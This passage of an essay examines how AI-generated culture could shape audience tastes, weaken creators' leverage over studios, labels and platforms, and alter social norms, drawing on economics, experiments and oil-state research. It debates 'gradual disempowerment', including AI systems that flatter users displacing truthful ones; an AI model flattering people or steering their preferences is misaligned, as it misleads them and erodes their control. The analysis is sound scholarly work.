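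Delegating a decision can also change it. Han and colleagues cite experiments in which people bargained more fairly when they had to program an agent in advance, and others in which people cheated more when they delegated, particularly if they did not have to ask for the cheating explicitly. So an assistant that follows a person's instructions faithfully may still act differently from how that person would have acted.

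An owner could test her assistant by judging a random sample of songs without seeing its choices. But a high rate of agreement may be misleading. If she would reject 2 per cent of songs as hurtful and her assistant rejects none, they agree on 98 per cent of songs, but the assistant misses every song she most needs it to catch. The sample should therefore include plenty of songs she is likely to reject.

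Her judgement may also change. After her father's diagnosis, songs she used to love may become painful, and an assistant trained on last year's choices will keep playing them. As long as she hears the songs, she can skip them or complain, and both the assistant and the company can learn from that. When an agent reads a magazine for her, she has no reactions to the articles that could correct it, and the magazine's editors learn only what agents prefer.

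## When supply shapes what audiences want

In the calculations above, listeners never change their minds about ballads, however many they hear, but real listeners often grow to like what they hear repeatedly. If the songs on offer help shape people's taste, then people's choices among those songs are no longer an independent test of them.

Economists were debating whether supply shapes what people want long before software could write songs. Their usual starting point is consumer sovereignty, the idea that buyers' choices determine what firms produce. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that consumption is the sole purpose of production, and in the 1930s the economist William Hutt named the idea by analogy with political sovereignty. A record label that keeps releasing waltzes nobody buys will run out of money, even if its owners like them. The analogy with voters is loose because buyers have influence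 in proportion to what they spend.

### Wants that producers create

In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that firms create many of the wants they satisfy, mainly through advertising and salesmanship. He called this the dependence effect. If a company makes people anxious about their breath and then sells them mouthwash, its sales don't show that those people needed mouthwash.

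Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that this conclusion does not follow. People learn nearly all their wants beyond food, shelter and sex, including the desire for music and novels. If learned wants were unimportant, almost everything we call culture would be unimportant too. Hayek also argued that producers influence taste but no single producer can determine it, because each competes with other producers and with everything else that influences a person.

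Hayek was right that a learned taste can be a person's own. But his point about competition depends on how many independent influences there are. If a few AI systems wrote most songs and had similar tastes, as language models seem to have in prose, listeners would have fewer rival influences. Friends and family would still be independent influences, unless they had learned their tastes from the same systems.

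In 1977, George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed instead that economists treat basic tastes as stable over time and similar from person to person. On their account, someone who listens to a lot of classical music enjoys it more each year because she becomes a more skilled listener, while her underlying taste stays the same. Economists can then judge whether she is better off than before, since they apply one fixed standard throughout. The proposal is also hard to refute, because an economist can redescribe almost any change in what people choose as a change in their skills.

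In a 1998 review, Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other institutions shape preferences well beyond the effects of advertising, by influencing what people do all day, how they interpret situations and whom children learn from. On this view, people who listen alone through a music service may come to value different things in songs than people who sing the same songs together.

A further problem is that people may stop wanting what they can't get, without noticing that they have adjusted. The philosopher Jon Elster described this in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of a fox that decides the grapes it can't reach are sour. If a music service dropped protest songs and its listeners then lost interest in them, nobody would complain, and the company could truthfully report that there was no demand.

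### Can buyers keep culture in line?

The researcher Tom Davidson relied on consumer sovereignty to criticise "Gradual Disempowerment" in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He expects AI to dominate the supply of culture. But if people have much more money than AI systems, he thinks they will dominate demand and therefore probably keep control of culture.

Davidson grants that AI could exploit psychological weaknesses, as he thinks TikTok already does. He replies that the people it exploits will visibly do badly and lose status and influence. He expects people who choose culture that helps them flourish to do visibly well, and others, including later generations, to copy them. He says this argument isn't conclusive, and he sets aside the danger of AI systems that don't do what people want.

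Kulveit replied that economists usually take consumers' preferences as given, but culture largely sets them. To some extent, he wrote, culture is what consumers "are made of", so whoever has overwhelming power to produce culture can set demand. As an example, he said he believes Elon Musk's views are influenced by anonymous accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have less than a ten-millionth of Musk's wealth.

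Davidson answered that people would own the AI systems that produce culture, and so would still control this influence on their preferences. He also thought that ideas bad for Musk had generally reduced his power, as the copying argument predicts. A commenter answering on Kulveit's behalf pointed out that people already produce clickbait for money. A company that makes it with AI would have human owners, but competition would push them to make whatever attracted the most clicks.

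The Musk example is weak evidence for either side. Neither man shows that the accounts changed Musk's mind, and writers who earn money from their posts have a reason to tell readers what they already want to hear. The reply about ownership is stronger. Readers gain little from a human owning the company that shapes their taste, and Davidson himself expects AI to concentrate wealth among a few people. A culture that responds to those people's money would still be under human control, but it might not respond to most people.

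Davidson's argument about copying relies on success bias, the tendency to copy successful people, so it works only if people can recognise flourishing. If a culture teaches people to admire whoever has the most followers, they will copy people with many followers, including miserable ones. The argument is most convincing for harms that people in any culture would recognise, such as illness, debt and loneliness.

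One of Kulveit's co-authors accepted that money and culture are tightly coupled, but saw no reason why this should keep either of them serving human interests. An ideology that favours handing resources to AI could reduce people's wealth, which would reduce their influence over culture. Davidson agreed that ordinary economic competition might shift culture towards such an ideology even while people were still rich.

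Another commenter suggested that abundant supply could make buyers more powerful. The commenter argued that the court of Louis XVI read Voltaire because few writers who flattered the aristocracy were as witty. If AI can write brilliantly for any cause, people need not tolerate hostile ideas to get good prose. Even if groups that favoured people paid for only 1 per cent of AI-made content, that share might be as engaging as the rest, and readers could choose it.

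This is a good objection to the idea that whoever produces the most must win. But readers who can always find brilliant writing that flatters them may also stop reading unwelcome truths. Davidson raises a similar worry when he tries to make the best case for Kulveit's side. He suggests that people may prefer AI systems that flatter them, and companies may then stop selling truthful ones.

### Following the crowd

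Salganik, Dodds and Watts ran the best-known experiment on how other people's choices affect demand, reported in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). They created several copies of one music market and recruited 14,341 people, mostly through a website for teenagers. Each participant could listen to, rate and download any of 48 songs by unknown bands.

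Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. The rest joined one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how often earlier participants in that world had downloaded each song. All the songs began with no downloads. In the first of two experiments, each participant saw the songs in a random arrangement. In the second, the eight worlds listed the songs in order of popularity.

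In both experiments, all eight worlds had a wider gap between hits and flops than the group that chose independently. The same song could also do much better in one world than in another. Both effects were larger when the songs appeared in order of popularity. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by its popularity among independent listeners. By this measure, the best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

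*Leading the Herd Astray* (2008) reports a later experiment with 12,207 participants. The researchers inverted the popularity rankings they displayed, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. Most songs then moved towards their false popularity, but the very best recovered in the long run. Participants also downloaded fewer songs overall.

A platform can therefore influence which songs people choose without changing the songs, though these experiments don't show that it can change people's tastes. A participant who downloads a popular song may be relying on other people's choices to judge what is worth hearing, and may dislike the song a week later. The fall in downloads is mildly reassuring because it suggests that people can turn away from a misleading market.

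In Music Lab, the first of these experiments, nobody could write new songs in response to the charts. In *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets*, Gautheron, Marjieh and colleagues let 1,008 participants act as both audience and producers. Each participant saw up to 12 small black-and-white pictures, picked one, changed between 1 and 24 of its 256 pixels and added the result to the collection. The researchers told participants to make pictures that later participants would pick. They ran 128 separate collections for 60 rounds each. In half of the collections, participants could see how often others had picked each picture.

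Showing popularity counts made the collections less varied and the pictures' success more unequal. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 (equal success) to 1 (one picture gets everything), was 0.69 with the counts and 0.61 without. The researchers estimated that participants who saw the counts picked a picture for its popularity about 26 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent for similar choices in the other group.

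Showing the counts also changed what people made. With counts visible, 22 per cent of edits turned a picture into something fundamentally different, compared with 25 per cent without them. Participants more often enlarged an existing pattern. For the first 48 rounds, other people rated their pictures as less creative and less attractive, although the gap may have closed or reversed towards the end.

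These effects are modest and the drawings were very simple, but they show both halves of a feedback loop in which audiences choose what is already popular and producers make more of what audiences choose. An AI company that trains on popular songs would complete the same loop without any producer having to notice a trend.

### When taste follows supply

Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, add changing tastes to the retraining loop that Ferbach and colleagues studied. They describe each song by a list of features, φ(x), and the users' shared taste by a similar list, w. The appeal of a song is

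r(x) = w · φ(x),

which is higher the more closely its features match the users' taste, up to a maximum of 1. Users pick a song from a menu with a probability proportional to e^(τ·r(x)), where τ measures how strongly they respond to differences in appeal.

With very large menus, a song's share of the output then changes from p(x) to

p'(x) = (1 − η)·h(x) + η·p(x)·e^(τ·r(x)) / Z.

Here η is the share of the training data that comes from users' picks, h(x) is the song's share of a fixed collection of human work, and Z is the average of e^(τ·r) over the current output. Finally, taste moves part of the way towards the average features of the new output, φ̄:

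w' = (1 − β)·w + β·φ̄.

If β is 0, taste is fixed, as in the previous section. If β is 1, people want exactly what the system currently produces.

A simple case shows why the speed of this drift matters. Suppose there are only ballads and dance songs, which share no features, and the company trains only on users' picks. Listeners initially prefer dance songs, which have an appeal of 0.6 compared with 0.4 for ballads, but 80 per cent of the songs on offer are ballads. The table gives the ballads' share of the output when τ = 1 and menus are very large.

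| Round | Taste moves 1% of the way each round | Taste moves 30% of the way each round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 5 | 61% | 89% |
| 10 | 41% | More than 99% |
| 20 | 10% | Nearly 100% |

With the same listeners and the same songs, the outcome depends on how quickly tastes change. Listeners get the dance songs they wanted if their tastes change slowly, but if their tastes change quickly, they learn to prefer ballads before their picks can change the supply.

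Both outcomes look like a complete success to the company. Once only one kind of song is left, the definitions of taste and appeal imply that taste ends up matching it exactly, so its appeal is 1, the highest possible. Measured by the listeners' original taste, though, the average appeal of the output rises from 0.44 to 0.60 if dance songs win and falls to 0.40 if ballads do. Rising satisfaction may therefore mean only that listeners have got used to what they are given, whereas in the fixed-taste model it meant that they were getting more of what they had wanted all along.

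The model doesn't separately measure whether a song is good for anyone. Its calculation would be the same if ballads kept people awake at night. It therefore can't show that people would end up worse off, but it does show that we could no longer judge this by how satisfied they were.

Wei and colleagues prove that when training uses only users' picks, any song with distinctive features can become the permanent winner, provided that it starts with a large enough share of the output and a taste close enough to it. With enough human material in every round, the output and the taste instead settle into one final state, whatever the starting point. Their condition is

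η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1, with L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ).

Even if users picked almost at random, this condition would require at least five-sixths of the training data to be human-made. At the value of τ in the main experiments, the condition allows less than one machine-made item in ten billion. It is a worst-case guarantee, so much less human material may be enough in practice.

In an experiment with an image generator and simulated users, planes grew from about 10 per cent of the output to more than 95 per cent in 20 rounds when the training data contained no real photographs and users began by preferring planes. Cats took over when users began by preferring cats. When half of the data was real photographs, planes levelled off at around half of the output. With 90 per cent real photographs, all ten classes of picture stayed roughly equally common, whether users began by preferring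 planes or cats.

In these runs the supply followed the users' initial tastes, as consumer sovereignty predicts. The classes began roughly equal and tastes moved only 1 per cent of the way each round, so the experiment didn't test whether a lopsided supply can overcome contrary tastes. Software also made every choice and simulated every change in taste.

The model's main weakness is that it assumes exposure always makes people like something more. People also get bored, and some turn against things they see everywhere. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated AI assistant shifted people's views on the topic. This is evidence that AI can influence opinions, but not that it can make people like ballads more. The model's result depends on β, which nobody has measured for songs.

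Choosing which human material goes into the training data is also a way to steer taste. Wei and colleagues give a method for choosing it efficiently so that particular kinds of picture survive. In one test, a third of the training data was real photographs, almost all of frogs, horses, ships and trucks, and each of these classes stayed above a target of 8 per cent of the output. A public broadcaster could use this method to protect minority music, while a company could use it to move listeners towards songs on which it pays the lowest royalties.

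### What buyers have paid for

So far, buyers have not wanted everything that AI produces. CGTrader is an online marketplace for 3D models, which designers use in games, films and 3D printing. According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), AI-generated models made up 17.6 per cent of uploads between June 2025 and May 2026, but only 2.6 per cent of purchases and 1.1 per cent of revenue. The average AI purchase brought in about 40 per cent as much as the average purchase of other models.

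This comparison exaggerates how far buyers reject AI. CGTrader had accepted AI models for only about a year when *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported the figures, and buyers choose from a catalogue of more than two million models, many of them older. AI's share of that catalogue must therefore be well below its share of new uploads. AI's share of purchases also more than tripled during the year, from about 1 to 3.5 per cent.

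Quality seems to be the main reason for the weak sales. In CGTrader's survey, 20 per cent of buyers had tried AI-generated 3D models and found them not good enough, 7 per cent used them only with heavy editing, and 5 per cent thought they worked well. Consumer sovereignty is working here much as Davidson expects, but this is a favourable case because a model with a hole in its surface won't print, however many such models a buyer has seen. Better software could soon make AI-generated models pass that test, and songs and stories have no test like it.

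Even here, past demand affects what buyers see. CGTrader's chief executive told 404 Media in *AI Generated 3D Models Flood Market* that AI uploads were growing faster than AI purchases, which made ranking more important. The company ranks models partly by sales and buyer ratings. This helps keep bad models out of sight, but as in Music Lab, it can also give an early success a lasting advantage.

Art buyers may behave differently. Rogelberg also describes a 2025 Stanford study of an online art marketplace where buyers moved towards AI-generated images as the number of these images grew rapidly. This could be because buyers liked the images, because there were more of them to find, or because seeing them changed buyers' taste. Sales counts alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

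What people say they want can also differ from what they pay for. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 Americans the first part of a short story that GPT-4 had written in the style of the novelist Jason Brown. Half were told ChatGPT had written it, and the others believed Brown had. The researchers then asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each reader would give up, and how many minutes of typing they would do, to get the ending. A randomly drawn price determined who got it, so readers had a reason to answer honestly.

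Readers who thought the author was an AI rated the story lower, but they offered only 0.2 cents less money and 0.04 minutes less work, differences that could easily be due to chance. About 37 per cent of participants said they would pay more for human writing. Even in this group, Abel and Johnson found no significant difference in payment between readers who thought the author was human and those who thought it was an AI.

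The stakes were tiny, and readers had already begun the story, so curiosity about the ending may have outweighed everything else. Everyone read the same text, so the experiment compared labels rather than stories. It is still fairly good evidence that a stated preference for human authors won't protect them in the market if AI writes equally appealing stories for less.

The stated preference may still be sincere. Among those who said they valued human writing more, 64 per cent gave writers' livelihoods as a reason. A reader may want human writers to survive but see no point in paying extra by herself, because her few cents can't keep a writer in work. She might support an arrangement in which everyone paid. Market data show what people do with their own money at current prices, which can differ from what they want for their culture as a whole.

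### Standards other than current taste

Judging a culture by the tastes people had before supply shaped them would mean concluding that the drift towards ballads in the example above made listeners worse off. But it would also mean rejecting every good acquired taste. A child who would have preferred cartoons may be glad at thirty that somebody taught her to love novels.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed judging by people's "true" preferences, meaning what they would want if they had all the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were in a suitable state of mind. This standard can expose a song service that hides how badly its users sleep. It is less helpful for choosing between ballads and dance songs, because listeners may need years with each to know what it offers, and those years would change their taste. The standard is also no longer independent if people get their facts from the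 AI systems whose influence is in question.

Another standard is whether people approve of their own wants when they reflect on them. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt distinguished wanting something from wanting to want it. A man who watches short videos until three in the morning, and wishes he didn't want to, has a preference that his clicks don't record. Reflection is therefore a useful check on compulsive habits, but people also reflect with values they learned from their culture. Sahoo therefore argues that boycotts and public consultation can't be relied on to stop cultural drift, and that rules must be in place before it happens. But the people who write the rules also learned values from their culture, so they face the same problem.

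John Stuart Mill proposed comparing two alternatives by asking people who know both. Researchers could adapt this test by giving one group mostly ballads and another mostly dance songs for a year, then having each group spend time with the other kind. If both groups ended up preferring dance songs, that would be good evidence that their preference was not just a product of exposure. If each group still preferred what it had heard first, the test would not show which taste was better. The test also becomes impossible once one alternative has disappeared and nobody remembers it.

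Elster's work suggests looking at how people formed a preference. Ignoring protest songs is better evidence that a listener dislikes them if she could easily have heard them than if she never had the chance. This standard doesn't require anyone to decide which songs are good. But people can choose freely among many options and still pick something that harms them, and no service can give everything equal prominence.

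Finally, one can measure how people are doing without asking what they like, by looking at sleep, health, debt and friendships. These measures could show that a popular kind of entertainment was making people ill even if they loved it. But somebody has to decide which measures to include, and people throughout history have reasonably given up sleep and money for music. The measures also can't show which of two kinds of song is better if both leave people equally healthy. There may be no better judge of that than listeners who have heard plenty of both.

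## Cultural institutions that no longer need creators

Listeners mostly choose among songs that some institution has paid for or promoted. Record labels, studios, publishers, platforms and museums have always needed people to write, play and act, so they have had to offer those people money and some say over the work. AI could let these institutions stop relying on creators while keeping their audiences.

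Kulveit and colleagues make a similar argument about governments. They expect a state funded by taxes on AI profits to have little incentive to give its citizens representation. Political scientists have studied a similar problem in oil-funded states for half a century. Kulveit and colleagues also expect unions to lose leverage once employers can use AI instead of workers.

### Governments that live on oil

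The economist Hussein Mahdavy gave the term "rentier state" its current meaning in a 1970 study of Iran. He used it for a state that receives substantial rents from foreign people, companies or governments. Rent here means income from owning something scarce, such as an oil field, rather than from work. In 1987 Hazem Beblawi and Giacomo Luciani edited a book that developed the idea for the Arab world. Luciani distinguished states funded by domestic production from states that mainly distribute money from abroad.

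Beblawi (1987), in *The Rentier State in the Arab World*, defines a rentier state as one where rent dominates the economy, the rent comes from abroad, only a few people generate it, and the government receives most of it. A country that lives on tourism doesn't qualify if most of its people help to earn the income. In the Arab oil states of the time, oil provided more than 90 per cent of government revenue but employed no more than 3 per cent of workers. Governments passed some of the money on, for instance by giving citizens public jobs or, in Kuwait, by buying land from prominent families at inflated prices. Beblawi concluded that people who pay almost no tax demand much less political participation.

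A king who needs taxes has to offer taxpayers something in return, and many historians trace the early parliaments of England and France to such bargains. A king who gets his revenue from an oil field can avoid bargaining with taxpayers.

### The evidence from oil states

Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, tested the theory on 113 states between 1971 and 1997. He scored each government from 0 (most authoritarian) to 10 (most democratic) and asked whether oil exports predicted its score five years later, allowing for its earlier score, average income, the Muslim share of its population and a few other factors. He estimated that oil lowered the score of a state as dependent on it as Kuwait or Nigeria by about 1.5 points. Exports of food and other farm products, which take many workers to produce, had no such effect.

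The loss of bargaining over taxes seems to explain only a small part of oil's effect on democracy. Governments that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic a year later, but the link faded within two or three years. Adding taxes to the analysis shrank the estimated effect of oil by 17 per cent. Ross also found some support for other explanations, including spending on patronage and on the army. He reports in a footnote that oil had no significant effect when he compared each country only with itself over time.

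Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo made that comparison central to *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). It guards against blaming oil for authoritarianism in a country where bad government has left little else to export. Using data from 1800 to 2006, they found no general tendency for resource wealth to hold back democracy. Of 53 states that relied on natural resources, they thought at most eight might have suffered politically.

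In *The Big Oil Change*, Andersen and Ross (2014) reanalysed the same data and concluded that each side was partly right. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept most of the money from oil in developing countries, so it did little for the local rulers. Then governments nationalised the industry. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democracies at almost the same rate as other countries, but after 1980 the other countries became democracies at more than twice the rate of oil producers. Ross was defending his own finding, but the new result held up when he and Andersen compared countries with their own past, which was the test the critics had insisted on.

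The dispute continues. *Rethinking the Resource Curse* (Smith and Waldner, 2021) argues that researchers have mistaken the effects of particular events in the Middle East and North Africa for a worldwide pattern. *Taxation, non-tax revenue and democracy* (Prichard, Salardi and Segal, 2018) blames much of the disagreement on poor data about government revenue. Using better data, it finds a large effect that, as the theory predicts, follows changes in what governments receive more than changes in what a country's resources earn.

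Weigel's *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* provides the cleanest evidence on taxes. It studied a large Congolese city that began to collect property tax in randomly chosen neighbourhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1 to 11.6 per cent. Residents also became about 5 percentage points more likely to attend the government's public meetings or send in evaluations of its performance, an increase of nearly a third. So taxing people can make them demand more of a say. The experiment doesn't show that people stop participating when a tax disappears, or that the government did what they asked.

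### From taxpayers to songwriters

The theory maps onto culture roughly as follows.

| | Oil state | Cultural institution |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Government | Studio, label, publisher, platform or museum |
| Whom it used to need | Taxpayers | Writers, musicians and performers |
| What they could withhold | Money | Work |
| What replaces them | Oil | A catalogue that AI can extend cheaply |
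| What they may lose | A say in government | A say in what the institution makes |

Creators are a small group with special skills, so their closest historical parallel may be the merchants of Kuwait and Qatar. Ross cites Jill Crystal's finding that the discovery of oil made both countries' rulers less accountable to the traditional merchant class.

An example with invented numbers shows how creators could lose leverage before AI replaces any of them. Suppose a television series would earn a studio £100 million before it pays the writers, and that the writers could earn £20 million elsewhere. Suppose also that the two sides split equally whatever they gain by working together. The writers then receive

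w + (V − s − w)/2,

where V is what the series earns, w is what the writers could earn elsewhere, and s is what the studio could earn with an AI script. If AI scripts are worthless, the writers get £60 million. If an AI version would earn £40 million they get £40 million, and if it would earn £70 million they get £25 million. In all three cases the studio hires the writers and makes the better series. The AI only has to be good enough to make a threat believable.

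The same logic applies to the script's content. A writer may refuse to soften a villain who resembles the studio's owner, but a writer the studio can replace is more likely to give in.

But cheap AI writing doesn't produce rents the way oil does. Oil is valuable because most countries don't have much of it, whereas rival studios can all use AI. If every studio can produce a passable series for almost nothing, competition will push down the price. The rights to famous characters and old recordings will stay scarce, as will prominent places on platforms that people already visit, so the owners of those things should gain most. Andersen and Ross's history of oil also suggests that studios may not keep all the savings. A studio that rents its AI from another company may have to hand over much of what it no longer pays writers, as governments once left their oil money to foreign firms.

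### Hollywood before and after

In 2023 Hollywood's screenwriters went on strike for 148 days, and its actors joined them partway through. Both unions demanded limits on AI, among other things. Under the writers' new contract, AI output could not count as a writer's work, and studios could not force writers to use AI and had to tell them when material they were given came from it. The actors won rules requiring consent and payment for digital replicas of themselves.

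Both groups had leverage because studios couldn't do without them. ChatGPT was less than a year old when the writers went back to work, and no AI system could write or perform a series that many people would pay to watch. The studios' best protection was their stock of finished programmes, which kept subscribers paying while new work stopped. In July 2023 Netflix raised its free cash flow forecast for the year from $3.5 billion to at least $5 billion, partly because the strikes had cut its spending on production. No streaming service could have relied on old programmes for ever, but one that could use AI to extend its catalogue would be able to hold out much longer.

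The 2026 negotiations were calm. The writers reached a deal within weeks (Fortune, 2026). It lasts four years instead of the usual three, though the studios had wanted five, according to Screen Daily. About 90 per cent of voters approved it, but only about half as many writers voted as in 2023. In June the actors also ratified a four-year deal, which their union's leaders said would protect them against synthetic performers (Dalton, 2026, *Actors' union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Actors in television animation followed in October (Ray, 2026, *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New 4-Year TV Animation Contracts*).

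The writers kept their 2023 protections, because earlier terms stay in force unless the parties amended them, according to the union's summary of the new contract, WGA (2026). The summary contained little new about AI, as The A.V. Club's *Here's what the Writers Guild is getting in its extra-long new contract* observed. The directors' union won an employer-funded programme to train its members in using AI. Studios also promised that if they license material for AI training, they will meet the directors and bargain over any compensation that may be due. *DGA Members Ratify Four-Year Contract* describes this as consistent with what writers and actors had already agreed. A promise to bargain is worth less than a right to refuse or a guaranteed payment, and its value depends on how much leverage the unions have when they meet the studios.

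The quiet of 2026 has possible explanations other than AI weakening the unions. Writers may have been satisfied with what they won in 2023, and voter turnout tends to be lower when there has been no fight. A shrinking industry can also make writers less willing to strike, whether or not AI can write. The president of the union's western branch said in WGA (2026) that the industry was contracting but writers had still built on their gains from 2023.

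The longer contracts could help either side. They keep the existing AI rules in place until 2030, but by then studios may have much better alternatives to human writers. The actors' union magazine, SAG-AFTRA's *Summer 2026* (2026), reports that the studios proposed the extra year for stability, and that the union accepted only after employers made it worthwhile.

Ross's results are somewhat encouraging for the unions. In his model, a new oil field worth $10 billion a year lowers the democracy score of a country with an average income of $800 by nearly a full point, but that of a country ten times richer by only 0.16 points. Large discoveries did no visible damage to democracy in Norway or Britain, which had strong institutions before they found the oil. Hollywood's writers likewise had a union and a contract before AI could write.

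### Music that nobody listens to closely

Musicians who make background music have had far less protection. In 2025 the journalist Liz Pelly reported in *Harper's Magazine* and her book *Mood Machine* that Spotify worked with production companies that supplied cheap commissioned tracks for its playlists, which it called "Perfect Fit Content". By 2023 more than 150 playlists, including ones for concentration, sleep and cocktail parties, consisted almost entirely of these tracks. The production companies typically paid musicians a flat fee and kept the rights to the recordings, and many tracks appeared under invented artist names. Spotify denied that it encouraged its playlist editors to add them.

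Pelly's reporting covers every step of the rentier argument. Spotify didn't need any particular musician, so the musicians had little bargaining power and little influence over the music. One jazz player told Pelly that the aim was to be as bland as possible.

All this happened with human musicians, who were easy to replace because people who play music to fall asleep rarely ask who made it. AI makes replacing them even cheaper. Yet the bland tracks may have suited these listeners. The musicians clearly lost influence, but it is harder to show that listeners lost anything except the chance to hear something they weren't looking for.

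A platform also doesn't have to use the cheapest supply. Deezer leaves AI tracks out of its recommendations. But the company chose that policy itself, and musicians would have little power to stop it from dropping the policy.

### Record companies and AI music firms

Record companies earned part of their income from rents long before AI. According to the data company Luminate, nearly three-quarters of the music Americans consumed in 2024 was more than 18 months old. Old hits earn money without anyone recording anything new, and copyright law keeps others from selling them. Malik argues in *Rethinking the Rentier Curse* that research on the Middle East overstates the importance of oil and should also count rents that governments create by manipulating the economy. Copyright arguably creates rents of that kind, though its purpose is to encourage new work.

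In June 2024 the three largest record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued Suno and Udio, two firms whose AI systems generate songs from written requests. They accused both firms of copying recordings to train their models and sought up to $150,000 for each work. Universal settled with Udio in October 2025, and Warner settled with both firms the following month. The settlements came with licences for new AI music services, due in 2026. Udio also angered many users by stopping them from downloading the songs they had generated.

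The record companies gained leverage because they owned the recordings the AI firms had used and could threaten them with ruinous damages. Musicians gained less. Warner said its artists could decide whether Suno's new services used their names, voices and likenesses, which gives a famous singer some leverage. A session drummer on the same records has no recognisable voice to license and usually doesn't own the recordings.

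Licence fees from AI firms are the nearest thing in culture to oil revenue as Beblawi describes it. They come from another industry, few people have to work to earn them, and the institution receives them directly. A record label that could support itself on these fees would have less reason to sign new musicians or give them what they ask for. But models trained only on old recordings would fall behind musical fashions, so for now AI firms have a reason to pay for new human music, and labels have a reason to keep commissioning it.

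### Where the comparison fails

An oil state sells its oil to foreigners, so its customers can be happy while its citizens are miserable. But a record label sells songs to the same people whose culture it shapes, and it stops earning if they stop listening. Creators were like taxpayers only in that the institution couldn't work without them. The money comes from subscribers, ticket buyers, advertisers and public funders, and AI doesn't replace any of them by writing songs.

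Songs also differ from oil in that they earn almost nothing until somebody plays them. Making more songs doesn't give people more time to listen, so cheap supply makes institutions compete harder for audiences, which gives audiences power over them. The previous section discusses how far audiences can use this power when supply shapes their tastes.

These funders want different things. Subscribers have to find a service worth paying for, while advertisers need people to look at the screen, even if those people later regret the time they spent. A public museum has to satisfy whoever votes on its budget. An institution that stops needing creators will respond more to the groups it still needs, so the effect on culture depends largely on who pays.

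Creators also differ from taxpayers, who use their say in government to influence decisions that affect themselves, because creators don't necessarily speak for their audiences. A writers' union bargains for writers, who may want to make things that audiences find dull, so weakening writers could make a studio more responsive to viewers. But people inside the institution would no longer be able to refuse an owner who wanted to bury an embarrassing story, and viewers couldn't demand the story themselves because they wouldn't know it existed.

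### Institutions with almost nobody to please

A few arrangements come closer to needing no human support. The closest so far is streaming fraud, in which software repeatedly plays AI-generated tracks to collect royalties, as happened on a large scale on Deezer. Such an operation has neither musicians nor listeners, but its royalties still come out of what real subscribers pay, and streaming services try to stop the fraud.

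State media in an oil-funded dictatorship have a steadier income because the government can pay for them without taxes or subscriptions. AI could also remove the need for journalists and presenters, who sometimes resign or leak. The broadcaster would then answer only to the rulers. It would still need viewers to influence anyone, which would give the public a little power.

An endowment can keep a magazine running after its founder dies. A magazine that costs £2 million a year needs a £50 million endowment if it spends 4 per cent of the capital annually. An endowment of £1.25 million would be enough if AI cut the cost to £50,000. Many more people could then set up a publication that continued indefinitely without writers, readers or advertisers. Trustees and courts could still intervene, but they would have no financial reason to. A magazine that nobody read would have little direct influence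 on human culture, but AI developers might still collect its articles as training text, and its founder's views could then reach people who had never heard of it.

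## Social norms when AI does the enforcing

People can ignore a magazine they dislike, but a rule is harder to ignore because other people may punish anyone who breaks it. Until recently, only people could punish rule-breakers, so ordinary people had some influence over which rules lasted.

In an invented example, the residents of a block of flats keep quiet after nine in the evening, although their leases don't require it. A resident who plays music at ten can expect a neighbour to knock on her door, and if she does it every night, her neighbours will stop taking in her parcels.

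Residents who keep quiet are following a social norm, an informal rule that governs behaviour in a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes how the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains such rules by what people expect of one another. Residents prefer to keep quiet on the condition that they believe the others do (an empirical expectation) and believe the others think people ought to (a normative expectation). Brushing one's teeth is a shared habit but not a social norm, because people would do it whatever they expected of others.

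A norm can affect people even when nobody seems to be following it. The encyclopedia cites the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report that starving Ik hunter-gatherers hunted alone to avoid having to share their prey. They shared nothing, but the norm of sharing still applied and changed how they hunted.

### When it pays to comply

A sanction is a reward or penalty that upholds a norm, from disapproval to exclusion. Someone who cares only about gains and penalties will comply if

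q × S > G,

where q is the chance of a sanction, S is what the sanction costs her, and G is what she gains by breaking the rule. If late music is worth 2 to a resident and a penalty costs her 6, she keeps quiet as long as the chance of a penalty is above one in three.

No single neighbour has to punish that often. If five neighbours hear the music, each decides independently whether to punish, and several complaints are no worse than one, then

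q = 1 − (1 − p)⁵,

where p is the chance that any one neighbour punishes. This reaches one third when p is about 0.08, so each neighbour need punish only about 8 per cent of the time. With 20 neighbours in earshot, 2 per cent is enough.

Sanctions explain only part of compliance, since people often follow norms when nobody could catch them. Guilt has the same effect in the formula as a smaller gain, so if it reduces the resident's gain by 1, the chance of a penalty need only exceed one in six. Bicchieri suggests that people learn norms in small groups whose members watch one another, then follow them by default until the disadvantages clearly outweigh the benefits.

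The formula has no term for whether a rule does any good, so it works the same way for a rule that lets nurses sleep before an early shift and one that forbids residents to speak to the family on the ground floor.

### Paying to punish

Knocking on a door is unpleasant and may make an enemy, so each neighbour would rather leave it to somebody else. Yet people do punish others at their own expense. In 2002 the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter reported an experiment with a common fund. A group earned most if everyone contributed, but each member earned more by holding back. Many people paid to punish others, even though the groups changed every round and they could not benefit if the person they punished behaved better later. Cooperation was high when people could punish and broke down when they couldn't. Fehr and Gächter attributed the punishment to negative emotions such as anger at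 those who held back.

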